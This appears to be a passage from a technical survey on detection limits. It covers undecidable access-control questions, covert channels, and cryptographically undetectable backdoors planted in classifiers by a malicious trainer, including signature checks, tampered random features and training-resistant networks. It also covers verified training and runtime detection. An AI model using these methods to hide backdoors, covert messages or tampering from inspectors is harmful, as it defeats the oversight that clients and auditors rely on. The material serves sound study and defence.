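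They also found that rewriting a program can enforce some policies that monitoring cannot. Suppose an administrator wants to hide the existence of a file from untrusted programs. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor cannot enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with what the program would have done without the file. But the administrator can change the program so that any directory listing it requests leaves out the file. The administrator doesn't need to know whether the program would have reacted to the file, because a program that would have ignored it behaves as before and one that would have reacted no longer can.

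### Predicting where permissions will end up

Security based on limits also raises undecidable questions. Suppose Sam owns a file and is considering giving Joe permission to read it. Sam wants to know whether this could eventually let a stranger read it too. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every access-control system.

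Their model records permissions in a table, with a row for each user or process, a column for each thing they might access, and a list of rights in each cell. The system also has a fixed set of commands. Each checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, makes changes such as adding or deleting a right, or creating a new user or file. The question is whether some sequence of commands could add a particular right to a cell that did not already contain it.

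The proof shows that such a table can act as a general-purpose computer. Turing's model of a computer is a machine that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In the access-control version, each process represents one square of the tape and owns the process for the next square, which keeps the squares in order. Each process has a right over itself that represents the symbol on its square. The process at the machine's current position also has a right over itself that represents the machine's state. Commands change these rights to match the machine's steps, and create another process when the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state, and whether it will is undecidable.

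The difficulty depends on what the commands can do. If each command makes only one change, the question is decidable, although it is NP-complete when the commands are part of the input. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected an error in part of the proof of this result. Harrison and colleagues considered this case too limited to be of much use, since it excludes even a simple model of Unix file permissions. If commands can make several changes but cannot create anything, the question is decidable but probably takes exponential time in the worst case. It remains undecidable in the "monotonic" case, in which commands can add to the table but never remove anything, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, lecture notes from Purdue University.

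Harrison and colleagues wrote that the theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems, because it means only that they must consider restricted or individual cases. Others found a useful restricted case the same year. Bishop's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder for which an algorithm can settle the question in time proportional to the system's size. Later researchers explored where the boundary between decidable and undecidable systems lies.

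This solution is easier to apply to permissions than to the programs they restrict. An administrator can choose simple rules for passing on rights, or forbid passing them on at all, in which case the current table already shows whether the stranger can gain access. A virus scanner has to deal with whatever programs other people write. Even under complicated rules, a monitor can refuse the command that would give the stranger access, although it may then block Sam and Joe from using a command that the rules seemed to allow.

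### Leaks that no permission controls

A correct table of permissions still covers only the routes that its designer thought of. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. The customer can forbid the program to write to the owner's files or send messages, but it might encode information in the bill for its services. It might open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by checking when the file is locked. It might also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program running at the same time can read the signal from changes in its own speed. Lampson called routes of this last kind, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels.

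Lampson's note describes a problem rather than proving a theorem. A program that retained nothing between uses and could not call any other program, including the operating system, would leak nothing, but Lampson considered such isolation impractical. He thought designers could block the known channels, for example by having the customer fix the bill in advance or by making the program's use of the computer follow a set pattern. But he doubted anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Defining "send" for Schneider's monitor poses the same difficulty.

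Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that designers could close the ordinary storage channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. To remove timing signals, the system would have to show each program an artificial clock that depended only on that program's own activity. Lipner was unsure this would work, because users can also tell the time by other means.

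Lampson suggested an easier alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit how fast a covert channel can carry information. At one bit per second, a program would need about 250 years to leak a one-gigabyte file, but about two minutes to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

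## Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Undecidability shows only that every virus detector must fail on some program. Cryptography can hide a randomly chosen flaw from all efficient detectors at once, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for machine learning models in 2022. In their example, a bank buys an accurate loan classifier from a firm called Snoogle, which then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which small details to change to get approved. The bank can test the classifier and read its weights before using it, but in some cases neither will reveal the backdoor.

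The paper defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change an input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier puts in the opposite class. Snoogle can therefore turn almost any application into a trigger, as long as the change stays within a set distance.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient detector that can only query the classifiers can tell backdoored ones from honestly trained ones. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even when the detector can inspect the classifiers' internals. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary data. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must also be vanishingly rare in that data.

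### A signature check beside the classifier

The black-box result applies to any classifier. Snoogle adds a component that checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the network outputs the answer Snoogle wants. Otherwise, it outputs the original classifier's answer. The network contains the public key for verifying signatures, and Snoogle keeps the secret key for making them.

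The original and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do if the scheme is secure. Forgery remains infeasible even for someone who has read all the weights, because they contain only the public key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build secure signatures.

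The input needs room for a signature, which in practice takes at least a few hundred bits. A loan form with a few fields may be too short, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values. Changing some of them by one step each could encode a signature without visibly altering the picture.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the backdoor is non-replicable, so seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone who lacks the key to make new ones. An applicant who bought one cleaned profile could not work out from it how to clean a friend's.

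However, an inspector with white-box access may still notice the signature check. The construction does not hide it, and a loan classifier has no obvious need to verify signatures. The inspector could then expose Snoogle even if they could not produce a triggered application. The bank could also run the check itself to recognise triggered applications as they arrived. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version of the check that fits into a four-layer network and looks more like the result of ordinary training, but they could not prove that an inspector would miss it.

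### A backdoor in the random numbers

To defeat an inspector who can read the weights, the paper uses a training method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by a list of random weights, adds a random shift and takes the cosine of the result. Training leaves these random numbers alone and adjusts only how much each unit counts towards the final decision:

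h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

For unit i, gᵢ is the list of random weights, bᵢ is the shift and wᵢ is the trained weight. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution, so the gᵢ form a round cloud of points in a space with one dimension per input.

Snoogle draws them from a different distribution, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The cloud still looks round from almost every direction, but along one secret direction the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. Snoogle's key k points in this direction, and its length makes gᵢ·k always close to a half-integer, such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding k to an input therefore shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, plus some number of full turns. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every hidden unit's output changes sign, and so does their weighted sum. This flips the decision, provided the sum was not too close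 to zero.

The proof that no efficient inspector can detect this backdoor shows that a successful inspector could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Suppose someone has a set of points and wants to know whether they come from a round cloud or from pancakes. They could use the points as the first layer of a network, train the final weights in the normal way and give the network to the inspector. The inspector's verdict would show whether the points came from the cloud or the pancakes.

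Joan Bruna and colleagues had already shown that telling such clouds apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, including approximating the length of a lattice's shortest vector. An efficient inspector would therefore give an efficient quantum algorithm for these problems, which underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. Assuming no such algorithm exists, no efficient inspection method can find these backdoors, including methods nobody has invented yet.

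Snoogle follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The theorem holds even if Snoogle gives the bank those numbers afterwards. The bank could then repeat the training run and get the same network, including the backdoor.

The key can change as few as d^ε of an input's d numbers, where ε is any fixed reciprocal of a whole number, such as 1/2 or 1/10. But the underlying lattice problem has only one dimension per changed number. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, the key changes ten numbers, and a ten-dimensional lattice problem is easy to solve. A meaningful guarantee would require the key to change more numbers, which means either a larger input or a more noticeable change.

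In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built small versions of the backdoor with standard scientific software. Six statistical tests found no significant difference between a backdoored network and a clean one. But the networks had at most 128 inputs, and Collins and colleagues warn that these sizes are not known to be cryptographically meaningful. The results therefore show that the mechanism works but provide little evidence about how hard it is to detect.

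### The parallel result for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The honest procedure draws the first layer's weights at random, averages the units' outputs and compares the average with a threshold. Snoogle makes the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few input features. Moving an input in that direction raises the average above the threshold. This backdoor can turn a rejection into an approval but not the reverse, which is enough for a firm selling loan approvals.

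Detecting the extra variation is a version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a direction of unusually high variance that involves few variables. Sparse PCA is assumed to be hard because of the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell a random network of acquaintances from one where someone has secretly added connections so that everyone in a fairly small group knows each other.

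The random-feature backdoors are better concealed, but triggering one means adding the same secret pattern to each input. Anyone who sees an application with and without the pattern can subtract one version from the other and reuse the pattern without Snoogle. Collins and colleagues note that repeated use might also leave a recognisable pattern in the bank's records, even though the network looks clean.

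| | Signature check | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | One hidden layer of cosines | One hidden layer of ReLUs |
| Access that fails to reveal the backdoor | Black-box | White-box | White-box |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard | Planted clique is hard |
| Can observers reuse a trigger on new inputs? | No | Yes | Yes |

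No construction in the table is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one exists for a natural training procedure.

### Which checks fail

Testing a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal any of the three backdoors, and reading its weights doesn't reveal the two that use random features. The backdoors also indirectly affect certificates of robustness, which guarantee that no small change to an input will alter a classifier's decision. Suppose an honest training procedure always produces robust classifiers, and Snoogle has a white-box undetectable backdoor for it. Almost every input to Snoogle's classifier then has a nearby input that reverses the decision, but no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from a robust one.

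An efficient certifier that approved the honest classifiers would therefore also approve Snoogle's, so it would be unsound. A sound efficient certifier would have to withhold approval from nearly all the honest classifiers too. This applies only to certificates that cover changes as large as Snoogle's.

It also depends on the honest procedure being robust, which the paper does not prove for either kind of random-feature network. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper does not analyse what an attacker without the key can achieve. They report that in the Fourier construction, such an attacker can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. The attack must also work on honestly trained networks, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish them efficiently from backdoored ones. The concealment theorem still holds, so the bank could not detect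 Snoogle's tampering, but an honestly trained network would also leave it with a serious problem. In this construction, the key therefore gives Snoogle less of an advantage than the loan example suggests.

### What the theorems do not cover

Both white-box constructions apply to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution provides a precise standard for what an untampered first layer looks like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that no such standard exists for pre-trained models, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of their weights. Training modern networks also changes their first layer, which could disrupt a pattern planted there. Later papers extend the results to some deep networks, as the next section explains.

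The theorems also assume a malicious trainer. An attacker with less control may not be able to plant a backdoor of this kind. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows this for attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on these examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger rule too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

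Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The result assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, which may be hard to obtain. It also concerns working out the trigger rule, not deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Even so, it shows that the secrecy in the 2022 constructions depends on controlling the random numbers or the weights, and that corrupting some of the training data is not enough.

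The paper does not imply that ordinary training produces undetectable flaws. Snoogle gets pancakes by choosing the secret direction first and drawing the weights to fit, whereas honestly drawn random numbers almost never form them if the network has enough hidden units. The theorem is about what a trainer can plant deliberately, so it does not show how likely training is to produce a deceptively aligned model by accident, or how hard such a model would be to recognise. It does refute the general claim that anyone with all of a model's weights and enough ingenuity can efficiently find whatever is wrong with it.

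### Defences that do not need detection

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor. They recommend research on ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them, and consider three. A later section on removing backdoors without finding them covers one of the three, adding random noise to inputs.

Another option is to train the classifier further, hoping to damage a backdoor that nobody can find. The signature check usually survives this. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the model's score on the training examples. None of the client's examples contains a valid signature, so the check gives the same output on all of them. In most natural designs, small changes to the check's weights don't affect that output, so gradient descent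 leaves those weights unchanged.

More generally, the paper also proves that a trainer can make any neural network completely resistant to further training. The trainer puts three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote on their yes-or-no outputs. Changing one weight can affect at most one copy, so it never changes the vote. Every gradient is therefore zero, so gradient descent changes nothing, whatever data or objective the client uses.

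This protection is weaker than it sounds. A client with white-box access would notice three identical copies, and could remove two of them or replace the vote with a smooth average before training. It would also look suspicious if gradient descent made no progress. The theorem covers only gradient descent on the network as delivered. The paper leaves open whether backdoors in random features can also survive further training.

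### Verified training and its costs

The remaining defence is verified delegation, in which the trainer proves to the client that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. This would catch a trainer that added a signature check afterwards. It would not catch one that tampered only with the random numbers, because every later step would be correct. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to close this gap:

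- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it sampled them properly.
- Several servers generate them jointly, using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

Similar concerns apply after training. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to check that a language model's outputs are genuine, based on the assumption that the provider cannot influence the random numbers used to choose each word. A provider that could choose these numbers might hide messages in normal-looking text.

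Proving that training was correct takes considerably more computation than training alone. Much of the research uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the data or the weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that such proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times at the scale of the largest models. It also reports that one system takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model. A full training run for a large model has millions of steps.

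Peigné and colleagues propose checking random samples of the computation instead, and estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Nobody has built the system yet, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. Their design requires the trainer to commit to the starting weights in advance, which prevents the trainer from swapping them later but does not by itself show that the trainer drew them honestly.

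A system with less overhead already works at a smaller scale. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact fingerprint of the model at every update and replay a random sample of the updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19%. Their method relies on a checking program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour. The verifier also needs a trusted copy of the initial weights. If those weights already contained a backdoor like Snoogle's, replaying every update would not reveal it.

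Some other schemes with similar names prove much less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs of training that certify only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, so the computation needed does not depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes this approach for language models. A company can use such a proof to show its model's performance without revealing the weights, but a backdoored model that performs well on ordinary inputs would pass.

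Verified delegation works when the client has specified the training procedure and needs only someone else's computers. A client who is also paying for expertise has no agreed procedure to compare the training run with, which Goldwasser and colleagues regard as a more serious limitation than the cost. Most companies that buy access to a leading AI model are in this position, since the developer chooses the data, architecture and training method, and usually keeps much of this confidential.

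## Whether the backdoor theorems reach deep networks, and the cryptography they rest on

The white-box backdoors of 2022 work only in networks with one hidden layer, and the proofs show only that efficient inspectors will miss them. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues showed that, within one class of deep networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor in a network of any depth. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether the trainer planted one.

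This backdoor lets the trainer change an input while barely changing the network's output, whereas Snoogle's lets it reverse a decision by making a small change to an application. Suppose a website checks uploads by comparing the network's output for each one with its outputs for a list of banned pictures. The trainer could produce pictures that look quite different from any on the list but that the website still blocks. Two such different inputs with almost the same output are called a collision.

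### The networks that the theorem covers

The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a table of random weights to produce a much shorter list of m numbers. The weights come from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances. If their input moves by some amount, their output must move by at least a fixed fraction of that amount and at most a fixed multiple of it.
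- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random compression of this kind is a standard technique because it shrinks data while roughly preserving the distances between points. The condition on distances in the later layers is needed mainly for the proof. If those layers cannot merge different inputs, any collision must arise in the first layer, where the cryptographic argument applies.

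That condition excludes many ordinary networks. A ReLU unit fails it because it outputs zero for every negative input, but a "leaky" ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of each negative input, is acceptable. The later layers also cannot compress, which rules out a classifier that ends by choosing between ten labels. Large language models are outside the class too, because developers train their first layer along with the rest.

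### Choosing the pattern before the weights

The trainer's key is a random pattern z of n plus and minus ones. To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds z to an input x. The first layer only multiplies and adds, so its output changes by its output for z alone. The trainer chooses z first, then draws the layer's random weights so that they nearly cancel when multiplied by the signs in z, which keeps that change close to zero. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same numbers for x and x + z, and cannot magnify the difference by much. The trainer does the rest of the training exactly as an honest trainer would.

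This leaves very little trace because honestly generated first layers contain such patterns too. For example, there are about a million ways to put a plus or minus in front of each of 20 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the best typically brings the total to within about 0.00001 of zero. Someone who chose the signs first and then drew numbers to fit would get a list that looks much like any other.

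The trainer's method would not produce exactly the honest distribution. A list with twice as many near-cancelling patterns is twice as likely under that method, because twice as many choices of z lead to it. If every list had the same number of these patterns, the two methods would produce the same distribution. Most of the proof shows that this number varies little from one honest first layer to another when m is much smaller than n. The total variation distance between backdoored and honest networks is therefore at most of order √(m/n), times a logarithmic factor.

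### What the bound means for an auditor

Suppose a network takes greyscale images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so n is a million, and its first layer reduces each image to 100 numbers. Then m/n is 1/10,000 and √(m/n) is 0.01. If the proof's unspecified constant is about 1, the logarithmic factor raises the bound to about 0.03. An auditor given the full weights of one network, equally likely to be honestly trained or backdoored, would then correctly tell which it is at most 51.5% of the time.

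Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test that comes close to the limit. The auditor adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. For an honest layer of this size, the expected total is 100 million, with a standard deviation of about 14,000. The backdoored layer's expected total is lower by about 100, because each of its 100 rows of weights has almost no component in the direction of z. This gap is so small relative to the standard deviation that the test gives the right answer about 50.1% of the time. If 1% of such networks were backdoored, a positive result would raise the probability that a particular network is backdoored from 1% to about 1.006%. To be right 95% of the time, the auditor would need over 200,000 networks that the same trainer had made independently.

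Unlike the guarantee in the 2022 paper, this one holds even against detectors with unlimited time. But it falls short of the 2022 definition, which requires every efficient detector's advantage to be negligible, because the sum-of-squares test has a larger advantage than that. The guarantee also weakens when the trainer compresses less. At a compression of four to one, √(m/n) is 0.5, so the theorem no longer rules out a useful detector.

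### How much the key is worth

A backdoor that nobody can detect matters only if the key lets its owner do something that others cannot. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by the backdoor strength, which is a ratio:

strength = (smallest distance between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z)

The outsider has the full weights and may choose any two different inputs. The trainer has to use z but can start from any input. A strength above 1 means the trainer's worst collision is better than the best one the outsider can find.

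By this measure, the Fourier construction of 2022 has a strength below 1, since an outsider can do better than its keyholder. The new construction has a strength of at least about 2^(n/m) divided by √(nm) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. In the example with a million pixels, 2^(n/m) has about 3,000 digits. Networks normally use arithmetic far too coarse for such a figure to mean much in practice, but the margin is clearly large enough that the key could be valuable.

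Leaky ReLUs usually pass on 1% of a negative input, and with that setting each added layer can weaken the guarantee by a factor of up to 100. Ten layers can weaken it by a factor of 10^20, or about 2^66. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless the first layer compresses its input by more than 66 to 1.

### Honest networks contain the same collisions

In the Fourier construction of 2022, tampering creates a structure that honest random numbers almost never have. Bogdanov and colleagues, by contrast, point out that every network in their class, tampered with or not, contains colliding inputs that no efficient algorithm can find. Only a trainer who has tampered knows one such collision.

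An auditor therefore gains little by searching the weights for signs of tampering, because whether the network has a backdoor depends mostly on what somebody knows, and the weights contain almost no evidence of that. Even if the auditor found a pattern that caused collisions, this would not show that the trainer had known about it. The useful evidence is about how the trainer drew the first layer. The precautions that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed for random numbers, such as having the client supply them, would stop the trainer from choosing z first.

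So ordinary training is also very unlikely to produce a model that exploits these collisions. Gradient descent is an efficient algorithm, and if the cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can find a suitable pattern in a first layer that somebody else has drawn.

A company could also put the same secret to a benign use by revealing z to prove that it had trained a model. Anyone could then run the model on z and on a list of zeros and check that the outputs were nearly equal. Nobody else could have produced such a z efficiently. Once z was public, anyone could use it to make the same claim, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect that zero-knowledge proofs would let the company prove its claim repeatedly without revealing z. The proof establishes only who drew the first layer, since someone else could have trained the later ones, and it also shows that the company holds a backdoor.

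### What the experiments tested

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small network to show that their conditions still allow useful learning. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer reduced the 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. A simple classifier applied to the network's output identified about 89% of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. They also altered a picture of an ankle boot with a scaled-up version of z. The network's output for the original picture was much closer to its output for the altered one than to its output for another boot. They had to compress the range of greys to leave room for the pattern, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

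The experiment does not test the theorem. Its m/n is about 1/3, so √(m/n) is 0.57, and the bound allows a detector with a substantial advantage. The factor 2^(n/m) is only about 8, which is too small to guarantee any strength once it is divided by √(nm), which is about 450. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate of the distance for future work.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard a planted pattern is to find in a single layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted pattern brought the layer's output hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best result from any of three search algorithms. This gap is far larger than the theorem guarantees, since 2^(n/m) is at most 1,024 for these layers. But untampered layers do not contain patterns this good, so a detector with unlimited time could find the planted one and recognise the tampering. They think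 it plausible that no efficient detector could, but leave the question open. In smaller layers, a standard lattice algorithm found the pattern when they planted it too strongly.

Their only direct check for traces was a statistical test of whether the weights in each row looked normally distributed, which they did. This is weak evidence that the planting left no traces, because the test measures the spread of the numbers in a row, while the planting affects how they combine.

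### Broader classes of network

In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues showed how to plant white-box backdoors in a wider range of neural networks, including language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, their main tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which can hide a component such as a signature check from someone who reads the weights. The method is impractical, and it requires honest models to contain obfuscated circuits too, because otherwise the obfuscation itself would reveal the backdoor. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a client who refuses any model containing an unexplained, unreadable circuit.

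Other 2026 papers extend the approach to more practical image classifiers, but their guarantees are weaker because they hold only against efficient detectors or rest on experiments. For language models of the kind companies now deploy, trained in the usual way, no published theorem shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor from a white-box inspector.

### Which theorem needs which assumption

Some impossibility results for detection are unconditional, and others would fall if someone found a fast algorithm for a particular problem.

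| Result | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem and the virus results | None | Proved |
| Verifying ReLU networks is hard in the worst case | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Signature-check backdoor (black-box) | One-way functions exist | Open, with many candidate functions |
| Random Fourier features (white-box) | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | No known efficient attack on unstructured lattices |
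| Random ReLU features (white-box) | Planted clique is hard | Open, but known algorithms are only moderately slow |
| Deep networks: tampering leaves almost no trace | None | Proved |
| Deep networks: outsiders cannot match the key | Lattice problems are hard | No known efficient attack on unstructured lattices |
| Kalavasis and colleagues' obfuscated networks | Indistinguishability obfuscation exists | Widely believed, but impractical |

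Planted clique is the weakest of these as a practical safeguard. Trying all small groups of acquaintances solves it in roughly n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The results on filters in a later section also use time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of time to solve however many computers work on them. These puzzles require a separate assumption.

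### Attacks on cryptography in 2026

AI models have made it much cheaper to look for weaknesses in these assumptions. The attack on HAWK that Anthropic reported in July took its Mythos Preview model about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The security company zkSecurity noted that HAWK then dropped out of the competition to become a US standard. But the attack still takes exponential time, and it exploits a symmetry specific to HAWK's lattice. A backdoor that used HAWK signatures would need longer keys or a different scheme. The theorem about signature checks would still hold, since it requires only that some secure scheme exists.

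Anthropic's November papers on lattices are more relevant to the white-box results. They concern structured lattices, whose algebraic regularities make encryption faster. The most practical attacks ignore this structure and treat such lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that uses the structure. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial as the structured components get larger.

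The algorithm does not yet threaten the post-quantum standards because they keep those components small. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), outside cryptographers calculated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions. They expect the attack to improve but do not know whether improvements will reduce the number of operations needed to break the standards.

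The more important finding for backdoors is that Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group judged that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for cryptography based on these lattices. Both lattice-based backdoor theorems rely on unstructured lattices, because their weights are random numbers with no algebraic pattern. The November papers therefore leave both theorems at least as well supported as before.

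Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement of 5 December that the weaknesses they had found in current internet cryptography while testing unreleased models were unrelated to the lattice papers. They are not publishing their methods and did not name the mathematics involved, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement which signature schemes a backdoor could still safely use. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in their July paper that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic primitive and were not expected to. That expectation now looks too confident, although their own assumption is still intact.

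In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow any algorithm must be on a standard NP-complete problem, but the result had almost no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. None of the theorems in the table depends on the hypothesis, and the new algorithm is still too slow to show that P = NP.

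Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. Stress-testing also strengthens the theorems that she and her colleagues built on that cryptography, because a lattice problem that has survived months of attack by capable models is a better foundation than one that only a few specialists have studied.

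### What a broken assumption would change

If one of these assumptions failed, someone would still have to build the detector the theorem had ruled out. This might be easy for a planted backdoor. For example, anyone who could forge signatures could take the public key from Snoogle's network and produce a triggered application.

A model that went wrong in ordinary training contains no public key or secret direction. Inspectors struggle with such models because they do not know what the flaw looks like in the weights, or often which behaviour to look for, and breaking every signature scheme in use would not help them find out.

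A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would do more, because it would also make verifying ReLU networks efficient. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes that even if P = NP, the consequences for cryptography would depend on how efficiently the problems could be solved in practice. The same is true of verification. Developers would still need a precise property to verify.

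A fast lattice algorithm might let outsiders find collisions as good as the trainer's in the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, whether or not the networks are backdoored. The key would then give the trainer no advantage, and every network in the class would become easier to attack. Tampering would be no easier to detect, because that part of the theorem doesn't depend on lattice problems being hard.

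## Catching a backdoor at the moment it is triggered

The backdoor theorems so far limit only static detection. Runtime detection is easier in one respect, because the defender already has the suspect input and only has to tell whether it is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues used the game described in the first section to work out when the defender can do this.

### The order of play

The functions in the game answer yes or no, and they all come from a class that both sides know, such as all circuits up to a given size. The game has five steps:

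1. The defender fixes a detection strategy, which the attacker may know.
2. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f.
3. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
4. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must differ from f on x*, but the probability that it differs from f on a random input must be at most ε.
5. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender accepts or rejects.

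The defender sees the code of the function it receives and can run it on as many random inputs as it likes, but it never sees the other function for comparison.

If the attacker chose the trigger, the defender could only guess, as the first section explained. The same can happen if the trigger is random but the attacker sees it before choosing f. Suppose each function in the class accepts exactly one n-bit password. The attacker could make the trigger the password of f, then give f* a different random password. This reverses the usual backdoor, since f accepts the trigger and f* rejects it. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would have a function with a random password and an unrelated random input, so it could only guess.

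Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to f before the trigger is chosen at random, so the trigger is almost certainly not f's password. The only valid f* is then the function whose password is the trigger. The defender can reject whenever the function outputs yes, and will almost always be right.

### What a detector with unlimited time can achieve

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "approve anyone who earns more than θ" can approve or reject any single applicant. But no such rule approves the lower earner of two applicants and rejects the higher earner, so the VC dimension is 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number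 of parameters, according to ARC.

Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee, with no limit on computing time, is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC·ε)).

The symbol Θ means that the chance of losing is proportional to VC·ε, up to a constant factor the theorem does not specify. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning if and only if ε is small compared with 1/VC.

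The defender can win by relearning the function it received. It cannot trust that function's answer on the suspect input, but it knows that the function agrees with the original almost everywhere. It uses the function to label a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from those examples alone, and checks what the new function predicts for the suspect input. It repeats this many times with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the received function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

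Each sample must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) examples per sample, so the chance of including such an input is at most 20%. The majority vote then outweighs the samples that do include one. If the defender uses a learning method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, with enough repetitions, it loses with probability at most about 15·VC·ε.

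For a class with VC dimension 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, each round of relearning uses about 200,000 examples, and the defender wins at least 99.85% of the time. A simple attack limits how much any defender could improve on this. The attacker takes 100 inputs that the class can label in every way, gives 99 of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last. They label the 99 at random and, if the trigger is one of them, reverse its label. The labels still look random, so the defender can only guess.

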